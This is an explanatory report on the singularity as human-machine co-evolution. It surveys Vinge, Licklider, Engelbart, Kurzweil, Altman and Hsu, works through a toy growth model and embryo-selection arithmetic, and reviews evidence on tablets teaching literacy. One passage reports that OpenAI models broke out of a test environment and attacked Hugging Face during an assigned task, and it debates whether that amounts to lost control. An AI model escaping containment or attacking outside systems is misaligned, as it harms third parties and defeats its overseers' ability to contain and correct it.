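# The singularity as co-evolution of humans and machines

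## What the singularity and co-evolution mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technology changes too fast or too strangely for people living before it to predict. In most accounts, engineers build a machine cleverer than themselves, it designs one cleverer still, and people have no further part in the process. In a less familiar account, people change too. Machines learn human language and skills, people adjust their speech, habits and abilities to the machines they use, and each change alters what the other side has to adapt to next. Biologists call this kind of mutual change co-evolution. Writers who apply the idea to people and machines disagree about where it leads. Both may become more capable, they may converge at a low level of ability, or machines may advance faster than people. Some doubt that a singularity will happen at all.

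### Three senses of one word

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave "singularity" the meaning most later writers start from. He said it arrives when technology produces minds greater than human ones, because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His argument is about speed. Animals solve new problems roughly as fast as natural selection lets them. People can try things out in their heads first, which Vinge reckoned was thousands of times faster for many problems. He argued that a mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, and that it could make minds better than itself in even less time. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

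Vernor Vinge listed four ways the singularity might come about. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent by itself. A large network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Later debate has mostly focused on the first, but the other three all involve people, so an account of the singularity that includes people fits the original idea.

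The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's essay, which quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant only more ordinary progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds this would produce a glut of technical riches and no singularity.

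That difference remains. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted views of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

- *Accelerating change.* Technology helps to make more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, from which a forecaster can read off dates.
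- *A limit to prediction.* Minds better than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, since to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move you must play as well as Deep Blue.
- *Runaway intelligence.* Intelligence produces technology, and once technology improves intelligence the loop closes. In the strong claim each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This is the "intelligence explosion" of the statistician I. J. Good.

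Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest claims support each other but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, extending today's chip trends to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that smarter minds will not change the pace. The strong claim about prediction also seems overstated on its own, because a weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely bet on who will win.

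It matters which sense of "singularity" a speaker means. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described one continuous exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change and hardly the event Vinge described.

Co-evolution relates differently to each sense of the singularity. Acceleration requires only that people and machines speed each other up. The limit to prediction depends on who is predicting, and people who improved along with their machines would be able to see further ahead, even if their grandparents could not have followed them. The runaway loop can also include people, as Yudkowsky described it. He imagined people with brain-computer interfaces (devices that carry signals directly between a nervous system and a computer) using their improved minds to design better interfaces. Most of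 the disagreement is about whether the loop still needs people once machines can do the designing.

### Co-evolution in biology, and what carries over

Two populations or systems co-evolve when each keeps changing the conditions to which the other adapts. Flowers and the insects that pollinate them are the usual example, but the partners need not both be organisms. *Syntax and the brain*, a 2024 paper on the evolution of grammar, uses the word for a loop between genes and culture, in which people invent new ways of speaking and natural selection then favours those whose brains handle them well.

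Terrence Deacon, a neuroscientist and anthropologist, built the best-known account of this sort in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) and restated it in the National Humanities Center's *Rethinking the natural selection of human language* (2010). Beavers build dams that create ponds, and over many generations their bodies have adapted to life in ponds. Deacon argues that humans likewise adapted to the symbols they created. Once survival depended on symbolic communication, brains that made it easier to take part had the advantage. Languages also adapted to humans, because every generation of children has to learn its language afresh, so forms that suit a child's limits get passed on and awkward ones drop out.

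Deacon added that brains and languages adapt to each other unequally. Brains evolve very slowly and languages change quickly, so we should expect languages to adapt more to brains than brains adapt to language.

There is less evidence that the brain adapted to language than that language adapted to the brain. *The Co-evolution of Language and the Brain* (Christensen, 2001) contrasts Deacon with Steven Pinker, who holds that people have a language organ and acquire language by instinct. Deacon's own evidence is indirect. He argued that if language were only about a hundred thousand years old, it should be fragile and poorly connected to the rest of the mind, whereas children acquire it even under hard conditions and it draws on much of the forebrain. *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin* (Gong and Shuai, 2015) simulated a population whose memory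 capacity started low and rose as a common language formed, which shows that this kind of co-evolution is possible. It is harder to establish that it happened in our ancestors. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* (de Boer, 2015) found that there was not yet strong direct evidence that selection for speech had shaped any cognitive trait.

Evolution by selection needs variation, inheritance and a filter, and AI development has rough counterparts to all three. Designers produce new versions, which inherit from human writing and often from earlier models. The filter is what people prefer and pay for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) compares human-AI adaptation to evolution in living systems and proposes studying training on human feedback as a form of cultural selection. In this training, people rate a system's answers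 and developers adjust the system towards the preferred ones.

Human-machine co-evolution differs greatly from the biological kind, though. Biological evolution has no goal, while a laboratory designs machines for a purpose and can discard a bad design before anyone uses it. Unlike organisms, machines also have owners. Han and colleagues note that existing models usually treat artificial agents as independent, when in practice a company may own many of them and have them act together. Humans can change almost nothing genetically in the time available. They change through learning, habit and schooling, all of which can shift within a few years and, unlike an extinction, can be reversed with effort.

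Deacon's point about speed also applies to machines. Developers can retrain a model in far less time than a society takes to reform its schools, so by his reasoning machines should adapt to people more than people adapt to machines. But machines pose a complication that languages didn't, because a firm can keep its product fixed and leave customers to adjust, and one product used by hundreds of millions of people may push them all in the same direction.

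### The loop that already runs

No future technology is needed to see people and machines altering each other. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, define the process as one in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender, a system that suggests posts, products, routes or answers. The cycle has four steps:

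1. People make choices on a platform.
2. The platform records the choices and trains its recommender on them.
3. The recommender offers new suggestions, which influence what people choose next.
4. The new choices go into the next round of training.

Librarians and advertisers have always influenced people's choices. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that five aspects of this influence have grown with AI: recommenders are present on every platform, they persuade better because they draw on data about the individual, they leave a complete record of suggestions and responses, they retrain quickly with little human oversight, and they connect enormous numbers of users and items. In 2017, navigation apps diverted drivers from congested highways into Leonia, a small New Jersey town, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Although the advice was sensible for each driver, together the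 drivers created the traffic on which the apps based their next suggestions.

Loops like this can drift away from the facts they started with. In a simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a program sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, those reports go back into the program, and after many rounds the predicted pattern no longer resembles the historical one. In another model they cite, a recommender has perfect information about its users, and their interests narrow quickly. Randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items both slow this narrowing.

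Generative systems, which produce text and images themselves, tighten the feedback loop between people and machines because their output becomes training material. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed the case in which users pick their favourites from a model's output, the next model trains only on those picks, and the users' tastes shift with what they see. In their mathematical analysis, whichever item has an advantage at the start eventually crowds out the rest. Adding outside reference data can change this outcome, so the collapse depends on training only on users' picks.

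Much of this evidence is simulated or theoretical because, as Pedreschi and colleagues complain, the usual data show what users chose but not what a system had recommended to them beforehand, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models. Only a handful of studies follow the influence in both directions. It is safe to say that the loop exists, but its strength is mostly unmeasured.

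Any singularity concerns what people and machines can do, so the loop needs a version defined in terms of ability rather than choice. A driver who takes a different street because an app suggested it has made a different choice but has not become better or worse at finding the way.

### Three coefficients

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers and no fit to data. Let $H$ be human ability and $M$ machine ability, both equal to 1 at the start, with time in years:

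$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aM, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = bH + cM$$

The coefficient $a$ is the effect of machines on human ability, good or bad. The coefficient $b$ is what people contribute to machines through research, data and correction. The coefficient $c$ is what machines contribute to their own improvement without human help. The Go program AlphaGo is an early sign of $c$. Han and colleagues cite its unconventional move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol as a strategy "alien" to human culture.

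| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $H$ after 5 years | $M$ after 5 years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | Both double about every seven years |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 5.64 | People stand still; machines come to double about every 2.3 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.43 | 6.06 | Both rise, and people fall behind |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.36 | People decline, and machine progress slows |
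| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3/$M$ | 1.00 | 3.00 | Steady gains, no explosion |

The third row deserves a closer look, since it is probably what many people have in mind when they hope for a partnership. Suppose both abilities eventually grow at the same rate $\lambda$. Then $\lambda H = aM$ and $\lambda M = bH + cM$, which together give

$$\lambda = \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4ab}}{2}, \qquad \frac{H}{M} = \frac{a}{\lambda}$$

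With the numbers in that row, people end up growing as fast as machines but stay at about 30 per cent of the machines' level. If $a$ is cut to 0.01, they settle at about 3 per cent. So a positive $a$ is enough to keep people rising, but keeping them close to machines takes an $a$ about as large as $\lambda$.

The model is crude. It reduces ability to one number, allows $H$ to fall below zero, and keeps its coefficients constant when real ones would change. It also does not specify whether $H$ measures ability with or without the machine. Someone may do better work with a machine but worse work once it is gone, in which case $a$ is positive for aided ability and negative for unaided ability.

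Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) present a more elaborate model in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. It tracks human cognition, data quality and model capability, and they describe three regimes: joint growth, a fragile balance, and decline. They report that the good outcome becomes unstable once reliance on AI passes a threshold, but their equations as written do not support this claim. With reliance held fixed, the equations are linear and have a single stable equilibrium at every level of reliance above zero, and more reliance lowers that equilibrium. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual and unvalidated.

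Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, split human ability into accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems, and let AI strengthen or weaken each. The ceiling on machine capability has one part that depends on human ability and one that does not, much like $b$ and $c$. Changing any single coefficient in the favourable direction raised both human abilities, and changing it in the unfavourable direction lowered both. But the direction is an assumption of the model. The studies they review are mostly short or correlational, and do not establish that people's abilities stay lower after the machine is taken away.

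The coefficients make the positions easy to tell apart. Those who expect people and machines to improve together need $a$ to be positive and reasonably large. This view includes Vinge's intelligence amplification, the use of tools to make people more capable, and what Altman has called the merge, the gradual or physical joining of human and machine minds. Those who fear that human ability will decline think $a$ is negative. How much that would limit the machines depends on $c$. In the fourth row, $M$ never exceeds 1.41 before human ability reaches zero, but with $c$ at 0.3 it is above 4 by that point and still rising.

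Others think $c$ will outweigh the other terms so heavily that the human contribution stops mattering, whether it is positive or negative. Sceptics reply that $c$ shrinks as the easy improvements run out. The last row shows this case, in which machines gain the same amount each year and growth is not explosive.

The remaining position is about how ability is spread among people, which a single $H$ does not show. Its supporters hold that technology can lift all humanity only once everyone has reached a common floor of literacy, ability and access to tools. In a mild version, only those above the floor benefit from machines. If half of humanity is above it, the average $a$ in the first row drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the long-run doubling time rises from about seven years to nearly ten. In a strict version, $a$ stays at zero for everyone until the last people have reached the floor.

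## The case that people and machines rise together

In the oldest and most hopeful account of human-machine co-evolution, machines make people more capable, and more capable people build better machines. Its supporters have proposed ways for machines to improve people that range from saving them time to editing their genes. Whether the coefficient $a$ is as large as the supporters need depends on these mechanisms.

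### A partnership with a time limit

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would come to need each other as the fig tree and the fig wasp do. The tree depends on one species of wasp for pollination, and the wasp's larva depends on the tree's ovary for food and a place to live. Licklider contrasted this with two existing arrangements. In one, a machine extends a person's arm or eye and the person does all the thinking. In the other, a few operators, "there more to help than to be helped", do the jobs that engineers failed to automate in an otherwise automatic system.

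In 1957 Licklider kept track of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then a few seconds reading off the answer.

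Licklider admitted that one man observing himself was an inadequate sample. Taken at face value, his figure also implies a limit. If a computer did the whole 85 per cent instantly, the other 15 per cent would still take as long as before, so he would finish his work a little under seven times as fast. That is a large gain, but a computer a thousand times better would add nothing to it. The limit may be too strict, because Licklider also admitted that he often chose problems because their clerical work was feasible, and with a computer he could have taken on better ones. Even so, saving time does not by itself produce a singularity.

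In the partnership he proposed, people would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely events. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and display the results. He thought language might be the worst obstacle, because people give each other goals, while programmers had to spell out every step for a computer. People and computers were already adjusting to each other. FORTRAN, an early programming language, brought computers closer to human ways of writing, and users of ALGOL, another language, had adopted standard notation that a machine could easily translate. He also imagined a computer that could read handwriting, and thought its users would soon learn to write legibly for it.

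Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he said people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. From that estimate, Licklider allowed about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in human history. The founding text of this view therefore predicts that people and machines will rise together for a while, but gives no reason for that to continue.

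### Tools that change their users

Two years later an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute suggested a way past the limit on saved time. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that better tools change how people think, in which case the remaining 15 per cent could speed up too. He started from the observation that nobody tackles a complicated problem with bare mental ability. People rely on four kinds of help:

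- *Artifacts* are physical objects for handling things or symbols, such as a pencil or a computer.
- *Language* is the set of concepts into which a person divides the world, with the symbols attached to them.
- *Methodology* is the methods and strategies by which a person organises work on a problem.
- *Training* is the practice that makes the other three usable.

Engelbart used the term "H-LAM/T system" for a human together with the language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He wanted researchers to redesign the system as a whole, because changing one part affects which changes to the others are worth making.

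Engelbart argued for this using what he called a hierarchy of capabilities. Writing a memo, for example, requires planning, composing, producing a copy and distributing it, and each of these breaks down into smaller skills. Some take place in the head, some in a machine, and many need both. Engelbart then imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that would copy any passage it was moved across. A writer could put down thoughts in any order and quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of the old one, much as people now cut and paste text on a computer. Because revising would take less effort, the writer could use more elaborate methods, such as keeping special files to draw on and add to, and these would make further methods practical.

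Engelbart also extended an idea from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits how its members see the world. Engelbart proposed that both a culture's language and its capacity for intellectual work depend on how people handle symbols outside their heads. In his account, people first learned to think in concepts, and then in symbols, which spare a shepherd from remembering what each of twenty-seven sheep looks like. In the third stage, writing and drawing let people move some of this work onto paper. Computers would begin a fourth stage by rearranging written symbols on command.

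Engelbart could not easily test a better tool, so he tested a worse one by fastening a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, hurried writing had to be larger, and writing the same passage twice tired an untrained arm. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and developed a different social structure.

The brick shows that a bad tool makes writing harder. Engelbart conjectured that it would also make people think differently, but he acknowledged the counter-argument that language changes to accommodate concepts people often need. The more modest claim that tools can extend what people are able to work out is hard to dispute, since most people can do long division only on paper.

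The research plan in his report comes closest to a singularity. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to achieve the next ones. He would start with programmers because they already worked with computers, anyone can check a program by running it, and better programming would speed up the research itself. He proposed letting a group of four to six people build tools for their own work, with little formal measurement. If no gains were obvious after about a year, the group would take a more scientific approach. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into systems for everyone else.

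This is a runaway loop that includes people, and machines improve only because people improve them ($c = 0$). Unlike the time savings Licklider described, the gain can repeat, because each round produces more capable researchers for the next.

Engelbart gave figures for the gains only in a fictional demonstration, where a guide says that three people working together with computers are perhaps ten times as effective as three without. Engelbart hoped for gains of this size but had not measured them. When the guide starts a procedure for defining a new concept, the computer questions him and directs the work, and he remarks that it is "now in the executive seat". Engelbart presented this as a convenience, but it is hard to say where such delegation should stop.

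Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" only if the amplified intelligence was understood to belong to the whole system of person and tools. The person's native intelligence stays the same, so his argument requires only that people become more capable with their tools.

### The easier road

In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay that gave the singularity its modern meaning, Vinge (1993) described intelligence amplification as a route to superhuman minds. He thought engineers were already amplifying intelligence, mostly without noticing, whenever they made information easier to find or share. He also thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

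He called amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than building a machine from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human mind. He thought amplification would avoid having to find out what people really are and then build a machine with all the same abilities. He also drew an analogy with the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that mutual aid between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. He suggested that new life might again grow out of a partnership with the old.

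Vinge proposed projects to speed this up. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Users could guide decision-support programs as well as get advice from them, and artists could combine their taste with a machine's ability to generate images. He thought people vastly underestimated the internet, which he saw as a combined human and machine tool. He also considered direct links between computers and the nervous system.

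In comparing the two roads, Vinge assumed that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one, but neural networks have made that doubtful. Developers can train a network on huge numbers of examples to write essays or play Go without being able to explain fully how it works. The machine road no longer looks harder, which removes his reason for expecting amplified people to arrive first. This does not refute intelligence amplification, since he expected each kind of research to help the other. But the order matters, because amplified people who arrive first will design the superhuman machines themselves. If the machines arrive first, people will get only as much amplification as the machines or their owners provide.

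Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly the safer approach, but said he could not. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He also suggested that, because evolution has left humans with a deadly attitude to competition, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from predators.

### The merger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which nobody could tell human from machine. He argued that technology would grow so fast that it would seem to "unenhanced biological humanity" to break the continuity of history, but that people who had merged with machines would be able to follow it. He set the date at 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion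 times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), kept the date and described how people and machines would connect. Very small devices would extend the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He promised that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". His confidence comes from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling roughly every sixteen months.

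This is good evidence about the price of computing, but Kurzweil's argument also needs evidence about how much computing a brain can use. Cheap processors make a person cleverer only if a brain-computer interface can carry enough data. *Publishers Weekly*'s review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* called the book a "fanciful prognosis".

The review also quotes Kurzweil as expecting superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces, which creates a timing problem. He has long predicted that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. For about sixteen years, then, people would live alongside machines at least as intelligent as themselves, without the connection that would let them keep up. Being able to adapt once the merger is under way would not help them during those years, when they would depend on those machines, and the firms that own them, to support human enhancement.

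In his two books, most of the machine intelligence also remains outside anyone's head. If everyone alive became a few million times more powerful, humanity as a whole would too, but that is less than one per cent of a billionfold increase. The comparison is rough because the figures are loose and nineteen years apart, but it suggests that a merger on this scale would not by itself keep people level with machines.

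Sam Altman's version needs no new hardware. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that people and machines had begun to merge a few years earlier, and that the process is hard to notice because it is gradual. In his account, phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He called this a "phase of co-evolution" in which AI changes people and people then improve the AI. He wrote that the merge might end with electrodes in the brain, or simply with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

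Altman thought a merge was probably the best outcome. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to form one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise people may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Some critics reply that merging would itself end the human species. The argument is also harder to apply to friendship with a chatbot than to electrodes, which might unite a person's interests with a machine's. The person and the chatbot remain separate parties, and the chatbot belongs to a company.

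Altman's own examples do not show people becoming more capable. The phones, feeds and search engines he cites influence what people do. In a footnote he says he wistfully remembers having an attention span, and that he is angry more often but turns the anger into productive change less often. If that is evidence about $a$, it suggests that $a$ is negative. His example of technical progress is an AI that "figures out how to build even better chips", which illustrates $c$, machines improving machines. The post makes a fair case that people and machines are changing each other but gives hardly any evidence that both are rising.

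In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group objected to Altman's announcement of the singularity. That month, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Elon Musk had also declared that "we are in the Singularity". Jackson said that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity, because the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models had been working on a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

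Jackson seems right that the attack on Hugging Face does not establish an independent intelligence. But his test is about how independent machines have become, and the kind of merge Altman describes would not require them to be independent. Altman's claim is weak because it is so hard to test. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the transformation is gradual and daily life seems normal throughout, every new AI capability can count as another sign that it has arrived. Measuring what people can do would better test whether people and machines are rising together, but neither Altman's announcement nor the attack provides evidence about that.

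### Better minds through genetics

The physicist Stephen Hsu proposed changing people themselves. In *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a Nautilus essay from about 2015, he described a loop in which machine learning finds the genetic differences that predict cognitive ability, and parents use them to select or edit embryos. The children would grow up to invent better machine learning, which would find more of the differences. Hsu, a founder of a cognitive genomics laboratory at the sequencing company BGI, expected the predictions to improve suddenly once researchers had data on about a million genomes.

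Hsu granted that machines seem easier to improve than people, who change one generation at a time, but he gave two reasons why people might keep up. First, AI research already strains the brightest human minds, and he found it hard to imagine systematic progress without a deeper understanding of how the systems work. This is close to Vinge's assumption and has aged the same way. Second, once machines reach human level, ethical considerations will limit how freely anyone can tinker with them. They may, but the same considerations apply at least as strongly to human embryos.

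Thousands of places in the genome affect cognitive ability, each by a small amount. Hsu estimated that improving all of them at once would raise ability by "very roughly" 100 standard deviations, which he equated with an IQ of over 1,000.

A textbook model gives a number of this size. Suppose that $n$ places in the genome matter equally, that each has a better and a worse version, and that the two are equally common. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of the better version at each place, and each copy adds an amount $\alpha$. The average person has one copy per place, so someone with two copies everywhere is $n\alpha$ above average. The genetic standard deviation is $\alpha\sqrt{n/2}$, and dividing one by the other gives

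$$\frac{n\alpha}{\alpha\sqrt{n/2}} = \sqrt{2n}$$

If genes account for half of the variation in test scores, this comes to $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations of the scores themselves. Ten thousand places would then give 100 standard deviations. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumptions are open to doubt.

Selecting embryos would fall far short of this figure, because parents can only choose among the embryos they have, and siblings vary less than the population does. If a genetic score predicts a share $R^2$ of the variation in IQ, the best-scoring embryo has an expected advantage over the average one of about $i\sigma\sqrt{R^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is 15 points and $i$ depends on the number of embryos. For ten embryos, $i$ is 1.54.

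| Share of IQ variation the score predicts | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 9 points | 12 points | 19 points |

The shares are illustrative, but if genes account for half of the variation, no score can beat the last row. The formula also optimistically assumes that a score works as well between siblings as between strangers. Some of what a score picks up may be the effect of the home that parents provide, which siblings share. Even with a perfect score and ten embryos in every family, a gain of 100 standard deviations would take about 130 generations, or more than three thousand years, if useful variation did not run out.

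Hsu was counting on gene editing to go further, but editing requires knowing which variants actually affect ability, at thousands of places in the genome. A genetic marker can predict ability just because it sits near such a variant, and changing the marker would then do nothing. Many variants also affect more than one trait, so a change that raises test scores might damage health.

The biggest doubt is whether the effects of genetic variants keep adding up at such extremes. Researchers estimate these effects from ordinary people, who differ from the average by a few standard deviations at most. Height, like intelligence, depends on thousands of places in the genome, and its standard deviation is about seven centimetres. By the same reasoning, edits that raised height by 100 standard deviations would produce a person nearly nine metres tall, whose body could not work. Nobody knows the limit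 for intelligence, but there is little reason to think it is near 100 standard deviations. The IQ scale ranks people against each other, so a score of 1,000 also has no clear meaning.

A much smaller gain could still matter to Hsu's argument. He attributed the computer revolution to a handful of people such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and a few more like them might speed up research considerably. But they would take about 25 years to grow up. We can model this delay by letting human ability respond to the machines of 25 years earlier. When machines depend entirely on people ($a = b = 0.1$, $c = 0$), the delay lengthens the long-run doubling time from seven years to about thirteen. When machines also improve themselves ($c = 0.3$), it lowers people's eventual level from 30 per cent of the machines' level to less than a five-thousandth. Genetic enhancement could therefore sustain a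 partnership with slowly improving machines, but it is far too slow for the faster ones that Kurzweil and Altman expect.

### How gains would have to reach people

All these authors assume that people keep receiving a share of the gain as machines become more capable. The model includes the same assumption, since $dH/dt = aM$ however large $M$ becomes. But the speed of learning or of an interface may limit how much people can gain in a year. If that limit is 0.3, or 30 per cent of their original ability, then with $a$ and $b$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.3, people would be nearly seven times as capable after twenty years, but at only about 1 per cent of the machines' level.

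Whether that counts as rising together depends on the goal. A sevenfold gain could greatly please someone who wants people to live better and understand more, but for people to keep directing the process, the cap has to rise along with the machines. Kurzweil's proposal would raise it most directly, by enlarging the brain itself, but his mechanism is the most speculative. Engelbart's would raise it in part, since better tools would help researchers find better methods of work and training, though he still had to fit those methods to human learners, who progress in small steps.

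Whoever builds the machine also partly decides whether people share in the gain. A firm can design a system that helps an employee think, or one that does the job and leaves the exceptions to the employee. The second may be cheaper, and Licklider refused to call that arrangement symbiosis. The technology does not guarantee that firms will choose the first.

People can benefit from a technology without becoming more capable themselves. Hsu's essay in Nautilus cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of modern economic output depends on quantum mechanics, which only a fraction of a per cent of people understand well. Everyone else can use a smartphone without understanding the physics behind it. Hsu expected most people to experience machine intelligence in the same way, as everyday magic, while enhanced humans drove events that ordinary humans could no longer follow. Vinge described a similar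 division in the best future he could ask for, where humans would become their own successors and those who stayed as they were could hope to be treated kindly.

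## The case that people must first reach a common level

Licklider wrote for scientists, Engelbart wanted to start with programmers, and Hsu put his hopes in a few more people like von Neumann. *Singularity the hard way*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, starts from the other end. *Singularity the hard way* argues that humanity could bring about its own singularity by first teaching everyone to read, and that this would be safer than building a superhuman machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

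1. Once people began to write things down and share them, human progress stopped depending on slow biological evolution and began to depend on technology.
2. Anyone who can read can study whatever interests them, so universal literacy would put many more minds to work on hard problems.
3. More minds would speed up technology, and after enough generations technology would make people superhumanly intelligent by today's standards, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces.
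4. This would take centuries at least, so a large part of humanity would improve at about the same time.
5. No enhanced person would then be far enough ahead to dominate the others or stop them from improving.
6. The resulting superintelligences would be "practically guaranteed to be human-Friendly since they will be human". On LessWrong, a "Friendly" mind is one whose goals are good for people.

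The post's claims about speed and safety require different things. Each new reader might speed up progress a little, even if some people never learn to read. But safety requires that hardly anyone be left behind, since a small enhanced group could dominate the rest.

### Tablets without teachers

News from Ethiopia prompted the post. In early 2012 One Laptop per Child, an organisation founded by the computer scientist Nicholas Negroponte, left taped boxes of tablets in two villages about 50 miles from Addis Ababa. Each village had about 20 children of first-grade age, and Negroponte said they had never seen a printed word. Technicians showed the adults how to use a solar charger, but nobody taught the children anything.

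MIT Technology Review's *Given Tablets but No Teachers, Ethiopian Children Teach Themselves* (2012) reported Negroponte's account of what followed. One child opened a box and found the power switch within four minutes. Within two weeks the children were singing alphabet songs, and within five months they had "hacked Android". The organisation's chief technology officer said they had got round software meant to stop them customising the desktop. They had also turned on a disabled camera.

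*Tablet as teacher* (Straziuso, 2012) describes a visit to one of the villages nine months into the project. An eight-year-old could rearrange the letters HSROE into "horse", and the head of the programme said that the children had learned more than they would have in a year of kindergarten. The adults, none of whom could read, were grateful for the tablets but wished the village had a teacher.

According to the LessWrong post, the children "taught themselves basic literacy", which is more than the test results support. Breazeal, Morris and colleagues, in *Mobile Devices for Early Literacy Intervention and Research with Global Reach*, tested the 40 children after a year. All but four could name ten or more English letters. Fourteen could read at least one simple word of the kind the apps had taught, such as "baby" or "bat". The study had no control group, but the children had started out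 knowing none of the alphabet and had rarely heard English, so they probably learned most of this from the tablets. Still, someone who can read a few words in a foreign language cannot yet study whatever interests them. The apps were in English partly because no suitable ones existed in Oromo, the children's own language.

The post concluded that world literacy could be achieved for the cost of one tablet per child plus transport. Breazeal and colleagues hoped to reach 770 million people with tablets that cost under $70. The hardware would then cost about $54 billion, which would be cheap if a tablet were enough to teach someone to read.

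Peru's government gave low-cost laptops from One Laptop per Child to rural primary schools and chose at random which schools received them first. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for an AI language tutor, describes the first evaluation, which covered 318 schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after fifteen months it had no measurable effect on test scores in mathematics or language.

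*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools for about ten years, which gave teachers longer to learn how to use the laptops, and again found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university. A later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), ruled out an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade exam results. Pupils became better at using the laptops, but not at using the internet or at reasoning. Their teachers were more likely to have had training but had no better digital skills, and computer use in class rose only a little. Some control schools also received laptops from 2011, which could have hidden part of an effect, but the findings were the same in the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

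*LLMersion* blames the software, arguing that no program those laptops could run was able to hear a learner, hold a conversation or correct a sentence. A later trial suggests this is only partly right. XPRIZE, an organisation that runs technology contests, offered $15 million for software that could teach basic literacy and numeracy within fifteen months, without schools or teachers. It tested the finalists' programs in a randomised trial in rural Tanzania.

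Education Next's *Taking Tablet Learning Global* reports that 7 per cent of the children could read a single word of Swahili at the start and 30 per cent could read full sentences by the end. Some might have learned that much anyway, but Bardack et al. (2023) put the effect on early literacy skills at 0.46 to 0.59 standard deviations, enough to move an average child ahead of about 70 per cent of children who had no tablet. Good software seems to have helped a great deal without having to hold a conversation.

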